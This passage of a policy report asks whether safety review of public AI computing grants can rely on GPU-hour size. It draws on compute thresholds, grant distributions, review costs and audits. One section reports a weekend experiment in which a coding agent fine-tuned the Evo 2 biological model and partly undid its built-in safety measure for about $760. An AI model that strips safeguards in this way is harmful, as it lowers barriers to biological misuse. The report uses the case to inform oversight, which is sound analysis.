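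For machines that contain several kinds of chip, some centers measure allocations in service units instead of GPU-hours. On Delta, an older NCSA machine, an hour on an A100 uses one unit and an hour on the newer H200 uses three, according to ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU* page. The ratio reflects relative cost, but it happens to be close to the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, so a unit provides about the same amount of training on either chip.

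The amount of training an award buys can depend on which GPU the recipient uses. Illinois Computes treats 11,250 H100-hours as roughly equivalent to 22,500 A100-hours, although the H100's peak throughput is more than three times the A100's. At 40 percent utilization, the award converts to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in H100-hours but 1.0 × 10²² in A100-hours.

Charges can also depend on how soon a user wants the results. Empire AI, a computing center shared by universities in New York State, charges one unit for an H100-hour and two for an hour on a GPU in its newer Beta system. Both charges double in the priority queue, according to *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (Harrison, 2025). A project that ran only in the priority queue would get half as much training from the same grant.

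### One grant, three answers

The next table applies some of these uncertainties to the company's million GPU-hours on H100s.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Dense peak, trillion FLOP per second | 989 | 989 | 1,979 |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of hours spent on the final run | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Training FLOP | 5.3 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

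The high estimate is nearly seven times the low one. If the program also didn't know the chip, and the company got A100s, the low estimate would fall to 1.7 × 10²³, about a twentieth of the high one.

These assumptions are all defensible. A careless reviewer could get a higher figure by using the largest number on Nvidia's product page, 3,958 trillion operations per second for sparse 8-bit work, and ignoring utilization. The million hours would then appear to provide 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the middle estimate. Errors of this size matter less for the student, whose 1,000 hours would stay below 10²³ FLOP even if the standard estimate were fifty times too low.

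### How the grants compare with known models

The lower tiers are large enough to train a small language model from scratch. The training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or 3.1 × 10²² FLOP at its unusually high utilization. A Rapid Access grant would cover that run, but a Gateway grant would fall just short even with a top-up. Gateway projects that have used over 90 percent of their hours can request a one-off top-up of half the original award, which would bring the total to 15,000 GPU-hours.

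Beam, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, is a much larger model whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining, the main stage of training. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

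Pretraining Beam would therefore take about 2.3 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. The largest AI Open Access grant would provide 60 percent of that. The largest EuroHPC grant would be just enough if it were on H100-class chips and nothing went wrong. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took twice as much computing as Beam's pretraining, or more than three of the largest British grants, so a public machine can support a run of this size if its owners commit enough of its capacity.

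Even the largest allocations are far too small to train the biggest commercial models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equal to 19 of the largest British grants. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require 250 such grants or all of Isambard-AI for more than seven years.

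Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. A grant fixed in GPU-hours therefore covers a shrinking fraction of the computing needed to train a leading model, although faster chips partly offset the decline.

These comparisons vary in reliability. Developers of open models such as Llama and Apertus publish enough detail to calculate training compute directly. For some closed models, Epoch AI estimates it from their scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose training compute is known, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2.

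The comparisons also overstate what the grants could train, because published totals usually leave out a developer's experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that its own figures exclude them. An academic team would have to use the same allocation for its experiments and its final run, unless it had other computing.

### When the grant runs a model instead

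Many projects use an existing model to answer questions, write code or generate data, which is called inference. The formula is a poor guide to what inference achieves.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the model's active parameters from memory. The processor is often idle while they load, so memory speed can matter more than peak FLOP. Nvidia's product page lists the cost of running one open model as about $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.02 on the newer B200. The H100 therefore costs 4.5 times as much per token, although the B200's dense 16-bit peak is only a little over twice as high. The two tests used different software, which probably explains some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index, published in November 2026, that compares chips for inference by their memory and the links between them as well as their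 FLOP.

A grant that is small for training can also support a lot of inference. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, or about 47 billion operations per token for Beam. At 40 percent utilization, a Gateway grant provides 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, enough for some 300 billion tokens. Even if memory delays cut that by 90 percent, the grant would still cover 30 billion tokens. The same grant would cover less than half a percent of Beam's pretraining.

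The grant's total doesn't include that pretraining. A Gateway user who downloads Beam starts with a model that took over 200 times as much computing as the grant provides, but a reviewer who looked only at the grant's hours would see a small project. The same is true of a project that trains an existing model further. The logged runs for *Apertus 1.5* took about 2 million GPU-hours, but they started from models that had already taken more than 6 million to train.

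Training and inference can also overlap. After pretraining, Reflection improved Beam through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reflection used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. If the chips ran continuously, this stage took about 7 million GPU-hours, roughly three times as many as pretraining. Each attempt is inference, though it serves training. Applying the 40 percent rate to all 7 million hours would probably overstate the arithmetic performed, but leaving out the attempts would miss much of the computation used to develop the model.

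## Does a bigger allocation mean a more dangerous project?

The company could train a sizable language model from scratch with its million GPU-hours, but the student could not with a thousand. Whether that makes the company's project more dangerous depends on how closely the amount of computing predicts a model's abilities, and how closely those abilities predict harm. This question took on practical importance in 2023, when the US government began using training compute to decide which AI developers had to report to it.

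### Compute as a first filter

The case for treating compute as a sign of danger rests on scaling laws, which are measurements showing that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it with more computing. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that lower error goes with better performance on real tasks, and that a model that performs better can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails at a job people rely on it for.

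Each step describes only a tendency. Some abilities appear suddenly as error falls, and performance on a few tasks gets worse before it gets better. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society could cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

They still want regulators to use training compute, because the better measures require testing a model that already exists. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and the machine's owner can check the figure without seeing the code or the data. A public program is in an even better position, since every applicant has to state on the form the computing hours they want.

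In their scheme, the threshold only determines which developers get questions. A developer above it would notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions to take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. For grants, this means a million-hour request should prompt a safety review but shouldn't count against the company in that review.

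*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that mistakes do little harm when the duty is light. A harmless developer who has to register with the government because of a threshold loses some time to paperwork. The paper argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples is BLOOM, the model that took about as many GPU-hours as our company wants. Aya 23 8B, a later model, easily outperforms it with 4.5 percent as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

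These comparisons are weaker than they look because they are based on parameter counts, and a small model trained on much more data can use as much training compute as a large one. But Hooker's explanation for the trend doesn't depend on them. Developers have learned to choose better data, to train small models on the output of large ones, and to give finished models tools and more time to reason. Much of this adds little or nothing to training compute.

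Heim and Koessler accept that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, a range that Hooker also cites. But they argue that the same improvements help large models too, sometimes more, so a small model is unlikely to leap several generations ahead. They also say that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, because they see thresholds as a first filter, which can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a final test.

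Hooker objects to the filter itself. She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can justify a particular threshold. She would adjust the threshold each year to reflect that year's models and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. But an index that relies on a model's measured performance would be hard to use on a grant application, because the model doesn't exist yet.

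Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by pointing out that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. This is a good argument for watching the largest companies, but a much weaker one for scrutinizing public grants, which are far too small to train a leading model. If our company used its million hours to train a general-purpose language model, the result would probably be weaker than Beam, which anyone can download.

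### What has changed since 2024

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews this debate and concludes that training-compute thresholds are useful for a first look but aren't enough on their own. Ansari points to models that gain ability by doing more computation per answer, to software that turns a model into an agent (a program that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps), and to small models that run on consumer hardware. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts. The lower figure is about 700,000 H100-hours, which fits within the largest British grant.

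Newer models also undermine Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pretraining, which they made partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much computing. Beam's reinforcement learning took more GPU-hours than its pretraining, so their count would leave out most of the computing used to train it.

Allocation size accounts for inference better than a threshold on training compute does, because a public program counts every hour against the allocation, whether the project spends it on pretraining, reinforcement learning or running a finished model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance, and allocations already include any inference run on the program's machine.

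### Hazardous work that fits in a small grant

The table compares several kinds of work with a UK Gateway grant of 10,000 GPU-hours. Where a source gives a price, the table converts it to hours at $1.80 per H100-hour, which Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. They called that price optimistic, and a higher one would give fewer hours. The last three rows are rough calculations from Beam's size, at the rate used for the earlier tables.

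| Work | Approximate GPU-hours | Share of a Gateway grant |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the protein model AlphaFold 2 on 2026 hardware, at $50,000 | 28,000 | 280% |
| Weekend experiment in further training a biological model, at $760 | 420 | 4% |
| Further training of Beam, at 1% of its pretraining | 23,000 | 230% |
| Distilling a billion tokens from Beam into a model with 8 billion parameters | 70 to 360 | 1% to 4% |
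| One agent task of 10 million tokens, using Beam | 0.3 to 3 | Under 0.1% |

Even the two rows that exceed a Gateway grant would fit within Europe's Fast Lane tier.

#### Specialized biological models

Some AI models are trained on proteins, genes or molecules instead of text. Most serve medicine and basic research, but a few could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. According to Heim and Koessler, specialized biological tools generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models.

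Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only a small subset have compute estimates, which range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. At the standard rate, one H100 could train the smallest of these in a few minutes but would need about 700,000 hours for the largest. Only 3.2 percent of the 1,196 models have any documented safeguards. Universities, the main users of the British machines, built most of the models surveyed.

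RAND, a research organization, has tried to sort AI biological tools by danger. RAND Europe started with 1,131 tools and selected 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment, according to Zakaria (2026) in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as red, meaning high concern, and 15 as amber. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest computing, and that over 60 percent of the red group are open source.

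More computing doesn't reliably make a biological model more dangerous. Epoch AI thinks that data availability and quality limit progress more than compute does, perhaps especially for abilities related to misuse. Hooker mentions xTrimoPGLM, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, whose risk doesn't appear clearly different from that of its predecessors. A screen set at 50,000 GPU-hours would flag xTrimoPGLM for review but not a retraining of AlphaFold 2, even though there is no good evidence that xTrimoPGLM deserved more attention.

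#### Further training of an open model

Open-weight models let a small project build on the work of a large one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey were built from another developer's model.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) reports a small experiment with Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to train the model further and partly undo a safety measure its developers had built in. The work took one weekend and cost about $760, and the student's request would have covered the computing twice.

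The model clearly improved on the material it had trained on, but its improvement on similar new material was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues judge the actual risk of misuse to be low, because other public models already outperform the altered one. The experiment is much better evidence about cost than about danger. If a future open model had a seriously harmful ability behind a similar safeguard, a reviewer could not recognize the danger from the number of hours requested.

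#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that this separates the deployed model's abilities from the original training run. It also states that the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length may require very few resources.

The table's example assumes that Beam writes a billion tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters learns from them. Training the smaller model would take about 34 GPU-hours. Generating the text would take another 33 if the chips ran efficiently, or ten times as long if memory delays were heavy. If the stronger model ran on a company's commercial service instead, only the 34 training hours would appear in the allocation. These figures are only a guide to scale, because a billion tokens may be too few for some skills and more than enough for others.

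#### Running a capable model as an agent

Some harmful uses don't involve training. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covers a warning issued by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on November 24, 2026. The NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise since September, as attackers paired automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to companies' models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and according to the agency the tools made attacks faster and cheaper but gave attackers no new capability.

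The NCSC's warning doesn't say how much computing is involved, but Beam gives a rough idea. Its parameters would take up about 500 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a user would need perhaps eight H100s to hold them in memory. Running on eight GPUs, the student's 1,000 GPU-hours would last about five days. Beam could process 3 billion to 30 billion tokens in that time, enough for 300 to 3,000 tasks of 10 million tokens each. An honest student testing software for bugs might use the hours in the same way.

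### What a grant adds for someone who could rent

Righetti and colleagues used rented hardware. At $1.80 an hour, the student's allocation would cost $1,800 to rent, and a Gateway grant would cost $18,000. Anyone with that much money can skip the application and checks like ACCESS's email rule and public listing, so most people planning something harmful would do better to rent.

A few might still prefer a grant because they have no money, already belong to a university group with spare hours, or want the cover of an approved research project. A light identity check deters some of them, but asking million-hour applicants harder questions would do little about the rest.

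Large grants are harder to replace than small ones. The company's million hours would cost $1.8 million elsewhere, and using them in six weeks would require a provider with a thousand connected GPUs to spare. The program therefore contributes more to a project's outcome when the grant is larger. This is a reason to examine large requests more carefully even if scaling laws turn out to be a poor guide to danger.

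The comparison with renting is less reassuring when the applicant is honest. Suppose a biologist with no computing budget wants to build a model that predicts how viruses escape immunity, and to publish it for other researchers. The biologist means no harm but might never build the model without the grant. Once the model is public, nobody can recall it. A reviewer who asked about the release plan could change the outcome, whereas a criminal asked the same question would get computing elsewhere. For small grants, safety review therefore probably does more good with careless or unaware researchers than with malicious ones.

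### The worst outcome and the likely one

The claim that bigger projects are riskier can mean that their worst-case damage is greater or that they are more likely to do damage. The evidence for the first meaning is much stronger.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, draws a similar distinction for biology. AI can raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts do something worse than they could before, and it can lower the barriers by letting more people do what experts already can. Raising the ceiling mostly affects how bad an outcome could be, while lowering the barriers mostly affects how often somebody tries.

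For general-purpose models, the amount of computing is a fair guide to the worst harm a project could make possible. In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which connects the growing threat to progress in the most advanced (frontier) models. In biology, the amount of computing is not a reliable guide at any size, because a small specialized tool can make worse harm possible if it has the right data.

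No study described here measures whether large computing projects cause harm more often than small ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The number of hours a project receives doesn't show what its users intend. Small grants go to many more people, and their projects have less experienced leaders and fewer colleagues who might notice something odd. The attacks the NCSC described in November became more common because the tools were cheap. However, Heim and Koessler point out that people will use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so a fault in the company's model could hurt people even if everyone involved meant well.

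A size-based screen can therefore catch attempts to train a large general-purpose model from scratch, long reinforcement learning runs that start from a strong open model, and the very largest biological models. The reinforcement learning runs may deserve more attention than training from scratch, since a million hours spent improving Beam could produce something better than any model people can currently download. The screen would miss most specialized biological tools, most fine-tuning and distillation, and nearly all misuse of agents, so a small request is not evidence that a project is safe.

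### Subject, data and model type as triggers

An alternative is to review projects in sensitive fields whatever their size. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, is a partial precedent. It set a lower compute threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data (Peppin et al., 2025), requiring developers to report them above 10²³ FLOP instead of the usual 10²⁶.

The lower threshold still depended on size. At about 70,000 H100-hours, it would have missed a retraining of AlphaFold 2 and the weekend experiment with Evo 2. Hooker points out that a developer could also avoid the rule by keeping biological data below half of the total. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute predicts the risk of such tools at all. To catch these tools, a program would have to drop the minimum size and ask all applicants what their projects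 are about.

"Biology" would be too broad a category, however. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of Epoch AI's survey, and much of that work aims at new drugs. Even among the 57 advanced tools that RAND assessed, about half needed no immediate action. A narrower question, such as whether the project predicts or changes the properties of pathogens, would send far fewer harmless projects to reviewers. RAND also plans a calculator that will let developers estimate a model's risk from its features and release plans. Applicants could attach the estimate to their proposals, although RAND does not intend it as a safety certificate.

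In biology, the data a project uses may be a better trigger for scrutiny than its subject. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models can't detect a user's intent or refuse a harmful request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model. Righetti and colleagues favor a proposal called Biosecurity Data Levels, under which researchers would need accreditation and approval to use the most worrying new datasets. A computing program could then ask for proof of that approval instead of judging the science itself.

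*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping such data in locked-down computing environments, where staff check results before releasing them. It notes that large training runs might need special clusters, which a public program would be well placed to provide. The main weakness of data controls is that they can't withdraw data that is already public.

Applicants could also name the model they plan to start from. This would reveal the computing already used to build that model, which the requested hours leave out, and reviewers could look the model up in assessments like RAND's. Naming the model would help less with cyberattacks, because the same general-purpose model can repair software or break into it. Frontier Model Forum says signs of misuse by agents may appear across their use of tools, code and data. A program would have to look for those signs while the project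 runs, since the application may contain none.

These triggers all depend on accurate answers. An applicant can describe a pathogen model as a vaccine project, and may believe it. Computing hours are harder to understate, because a project that requests too few will run out. Size is therefore worth keeping as a trigger for large projects, but every applicant, including the student, should also answer a few questions about subject, data and starting model.

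## How much review effort is saved by examining only the largest grants?

Computing grants vary so much in size that a program can review most of the computing it allocates by reading a small fraction of its applications. Award lists and usage records show roughly how small that fraction can be.

### A few projects receive most of the computing

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up much of the total. Wealth and research computing both follow this pattern, unlike human height, where the tallest 1 percent of people account for barely more than 1 percent of everyone's combined height.

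The most detailed figures come from XSEDE, the program that ACCESS replaced in 2022. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) covers 13,226 XSEDE allocations from July 2011 to December 2016. They totaled about 7.9 billion hours, mostly counted per processor core. The median allocation was about 50,000 hours, but the mean was twelve times that. The largest 1 percent of allocations held 36 percent of the hours, the largest 5 percent held 69 percent, and the smallest quarter held 0.6 percent.

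In these figures, a project with time on three machines counts as three allocations. Simakov and colleagues also report that 27 percent of projects accounted for 73 percent of use. They ranked projects by their largest single job, so this seemingly much lower concentration is weak evidence about which projects used the most hours in total.

Usage of ACCESS looks similarly concentrated. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) covers the program's first 16 months, from September 2022 to December 2023. The top 10 percent of principal investigators used just under 80 percent of the computing on its main machines, and the top 10 percent of about 11,500 users used about 90 percent.

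In the Maximize round that closed in September 2024, 90 projects shared almost 1.6 billion CPU-hours and over 4 million GPU-hours, according to ACCESS's *Announcements* (2025). By comparison, more than 2,000 projects run jobs in a typical month, according to ACCESS's *Impact* (2026). The company's million GPU-hours would have been about a quarter of the Maximize round's GPU time. There have been later rounds, but ACCESS's notice for the one that closed in July 2025, *Maximize Allocations Proposal Window Open* (2025), gives only dates.

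Most of this computing ran on ordinary processors, so it may be a poor guide to AI projects. DiRAC's *Project allocations* lists awards on British research machines, including Tursa, which runs on A100 GPUs. In 2026, 12 projects shared about 4.8 million GPU-hours on Tursa. The largest award was 52 percent of the total, and the top two made up 71 percent. But the largest award lasts three years and most of the others last one, so the top two hold about 60 percent when measured in hours per year. With only 12 projects, a single award can change these figures a lot.

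### Comparing the Pareto formula with the data

The economist Vilfredo Pareto gave his name to a simple model of heavy-tailed data. If the smallest grant is m, the fraction of grants larger than some size x is

p = (m/x)^α

and those grants hold a share of (m/x)^(α − 1) of all the computing. Combining the two gives

share held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

α must be greater than 1, and a lower α means more inequality. With α at 1.16, the top 20 percent of projects hold 0.2^0.138, or 80 percent, of the total, which is the "80/20 rule". The table compares the formula at this α with the XSEDE data, and the last column gives the α that would match each row exactly.

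| Largest allocations | Share of hours in XSEDE | Share predicted with α = 1.16 | α that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 36% | 53% | 1.29 |
| Top 5% | 69% | 66% | 1.14 |
| Top 25% | 94% | 83% | 1.05 |

If the allocations followed the formula, all three rows would give the same α. The formula works well for the top 5 percent but greatly overestimates the share of the top 1 percent. One likely reason is that no project can receive more time than a machine has and that review committees trim the biggest requests. The formula also gives the smallest quarter of allocations about 4 percent of the hours, several times their real share.

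The formula fails inside a program that accepts only huge projects. INCITE (2025) announced awards to 75 projects for 2026, out of 143 proposals that requested more than 141 million node-hours. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar break down the awards in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* as 37 million node-hours on Frontier, 29.3 million on Aurora and 2.45 million on Polaris, a smaller machine.

Fifty projects share the Frontier hours, with a mean award of 740,000 node-hours and a median of 700,000. Under the Pareto formula with α at 1.16, the mean would be about four times the median, whatever the minimum award. Nearly all INCITE awards are large, so reviewing only the largest would save little effort.

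### The cost of reviewing 1,000 requests

Suppose a program receives 1,000 requests whose sizes follow the XSEDE pattern. Staff spend 15 minutes on a light check of each one. A full safety review takes two expert reviewers four hours each and staff two hours, for a total of ten hours. These times are illustrative.

| Requests that get a full review | Number of full reviews | Total hours of work | Share of computing covered |
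|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10 | 350 | 36% |
| Top 5% | 50 | 750 | 69% |
| Top 25% | 250 | 2,750 | 94% |
| All | 1,000 | 10,250 | 100% |

Reviewing only the largest 5 percent of requests takes 93 percent less work than reviewing all of them and still covers more than two-thirds of the computing. Extending review from the largest quarter to all requests would take another 7,500 hours and cover only the remaining 6 percent of the computing.

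Reviewing only the largest requests saves less effort if small requests are quicker to read, as they probably are. If a full review took 30 hours for each of the 50 largest requests and four hours for each of the rest, reviewing everything would take 5,550 hours. Reviewing only those 50, the top 5 percent, would take 1,750 hours, a saving of about two-thirds.

Finding enough reviewers may be harder than paying for their hours. ACCESS sends each member of its review committee up to ten requests per round, and members also spend about six hours in each review meeting. If each expert took ten requests and each request had two reviewers, reviewing all 1,000 requests in full would require 200 experts, while reviewing the top 5 percent would require ten. INCITE used 109 reviewers to judge science and computing methods for its whole 2026 competition. People who can judge whether a biology model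 is dangerous are probably scarcer. Even for ordinary merit review, the National Science Foundation decided in 2025 to lower its minimum from three reviews per proposal to two, partly to reduce reviewers' workload, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*.

When a program accepts applications all year, its staff can't know which requests will end up in the top 5 percent, so they have to set a threshold in hours and review however many requests exceed it. Canada's experience suggests that raising such a threshold may not save much work for long. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the country's research computers, raised the minimum size for its peer-reviewed competition in 2024, mainly to reduce the number of applications. Applications fell from 707 to 670, then rose to 702 the next year as demand grew.

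Canada also shows how large users can escape a review based on requests. Researchers there can run jobs on spare capacity without entering the competition. They have no guaranteed share, but the Digital Research Alliance of Canada says many groups reach or exceed the competition's minimum this way. A program with a similar arrangement would have to count the hours people use as well as the hours they request.

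### When a review is worth its cost

A program should review a request when the harm it can expect the review to prevent is greater than the cost of reviewing. As a formula, the condition is

P × H × R > C + D

P is the probability that the project would cause serious harm without a review, H is the size of that harm, and R is the chance that a review would prevent it. C is the cost of the reviewers' time. D is the loss to legitimate users, including delays and the refusal of harmless projects.

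In another example with invented numbers, reviewing the student's 1,000 GPU-hours takes ten hours at $100 an hour, and the two-week wait costs the student $2,000 in lost work, for a total of $3,000. If the harm would be $100 million and a review would prevent it one time in four, the review is worthwhile when P, the probability of the harm without a review, is above 3,000 ÷ 25,000,000, or about 1 in 8,300.

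The company's review might take 30 hours and cost $3,000. Maximize awards at ACCESS start about two months after the deadline, so the safety review could run alongside the merit review without adding any delay. The total cost would then be the same as for the student, and so would the break-even probability if the possible harm were the same. If the company's project could do ten times as much harm, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 83,000.

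Review delays affect applicants for small grants most. The University of Michigan tells its researchers that ACCESS often decides requests for its small Explore grants in less than 24 hours. A two-week safety review would make most of those applicants wait many times longer, though nearly all of them are probably harmless.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody has measured P for either group. A program that thinks the student's P is 1 in 1,000 should review every student, and one that thinks it is 1 in 100,000 should review none. R is uncertain too, though it is probably lower for malicious applicants than for careless ones.

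### Covering the computing without covering the risk

In the cost example, reviewing the largest 5 percent of projects covers 69 percent of the computing. It would cover the same share of the risk only if every GPU-hour carried the same risk, which the previous section gave several reasons to doubt. If every project carried the same risk regardless of size, the review would cover 5 percent of the risk. If half of the total risk were proportional to GPU-hours and half were spread evenly across projects, it would cover 37 percent.

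The subjects of the largest projects are another reason for doubt. Half of Tursa's GPU-hours go to one study of the structure of protons and neutrons. At ACCESS, the most common fields in the September 2024 Maximize round were biophysics, materials engineering, condensed matter physics, particle physics and astronomy. The 2026 INCITE awards include work on turbines and fusion plasma. A safety reviewer who started with the largest awards would spend many hours with physicists who aren't training an AI model.

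A few of the large projects would justify a reviewer's time. One INCITE team received 550,000 node-hours on Aurora and 90,000 on Polaris to design new proteins from written prompts. Ranking only the AI projects by size would put such projects near the top of the list, but the program would first have to ask applicants whether they plan to train or run a model.

Hours are also a poor measure of how many people have access. Science gateways are websites that let researchers run jobs on a supercomputer without an allocation of their own. According to White and colleagues, 35,185 people ran jobs through gateways during ACCESS's first 16 months, three times the number who ran jobs directly, but they used only 3 percent of the computing. Each gateway runs its users' jobs under a single shared account, and 13 of the 25 gateways reported no information about their users. Gateways usually offer tools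 for a particular field, which probably limits misuse, but a ranking by hours would rarely flag them.

Reviewing every small application would be inefficient. More than a third of the XSEDE allocations that Simakov and colleagues studied went completely unused, including 55 percent of those in the smallest quarter. Reviewers who examined them all in advance would have spent much of their time on allocations that were never used.

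### Random audits of small grants

A program could instead audit a random sample of small grants after their users start computing, to check whether the work matches the application. Heim and Anderljung proposed similar spot checks in 2022. In the example, auditing 50 of the 950 smaller grants at ten hours each would add 500 hours. With the light checks and the 50 full reviews, the total would be 1,250 hours, about an eighth of the time needed to fully review every grant.

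Auditing 50 of the 950 small grants at random would give each a 1 in 19 chance of being audited. If one of the 950 projects were harmful, the auditors would probably miss it. If ten were, the chance of picking at least one would be about 42 percent. Random audits are therefore much better at finding common problems, such as applicants who misdescribe their projects, than at finding a single dangerous project.

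The audits would also give the program some evidence about P, which it otherwise has to guess. But after 50 clean audits, up to about 6 percent of small grants could still have problems, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the program would need about 3,000 clean audits, or 60 rounds of 50. Both figures assume that auditors recognize any harmful project they review.

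Audits might also deter people who are never audited. Someone who weighs the odds will break the rules only if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. At a 1 in 19 chance, the penalty has to be at least 19 times the gain to deter them. Losing access to public computers, and perhaps a job, could easily be that bad for a graduate student who wants to run an unapproved side project. Those losses matter much less to someone who needs the hours only once and used a stolen account to get them.

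Auditors could start with the job records that computing centers already keep. XDMoD can identify many standard scientific programs, so a project that promised to simulate molecules and ran something else might stand out. AI work is harder to check this way because much of it appears in the records only as Python, a general programming language. White and colleagues had to infer rising AI use from the growth of Python on GPUs. An auditor would usually have to ask the researcher what the model was and what data it was trained on.

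Audits also have to happen quickly. *Longitudinal user and usage patterns in the XSEDE user community* finds that small users more often have short-lived projects, and a British Gateway grant lasts three months. An audit in the final week might catch a user who broke the rules, but by then the user could have copied the finished model to another computer. If the program selected projects for audit within days of their first job, auditors could still stop some of them before they used all their computing hours.

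## Where could the thresholds sit?

Lawmakers have already set thresholds for how much computing an AI project can use before it warrants a regulator's attention. A public program could borrow these thresholds, although lawmakers wrote them for AI developers and chip suppliers rather than research grants.

### Thresholds in law

The table converts each threshold to H100-hours at the standard 40 percent utilization.

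| Rule | Threshold | H100 equivalent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 70,000 hours | In application since August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million hours | In application since August 2025 |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | 70 million hours | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ operations | 70 million hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
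| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | 70 million or 70,000 hours | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | 12,000,000 TPP (a measure of speed) | About 760 chips | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The lower EU number comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's *General FAQ* allows for exceptions, since a large model can be narrow and a smaller one versatile. The guidelines are not legally binding. According to Orrick's *EU Commission*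 (2025), an earlier working paper suggested a threshold of about 10²² FLOP, which a single British Gateway grant would exceed.

The higher threshold comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total is as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

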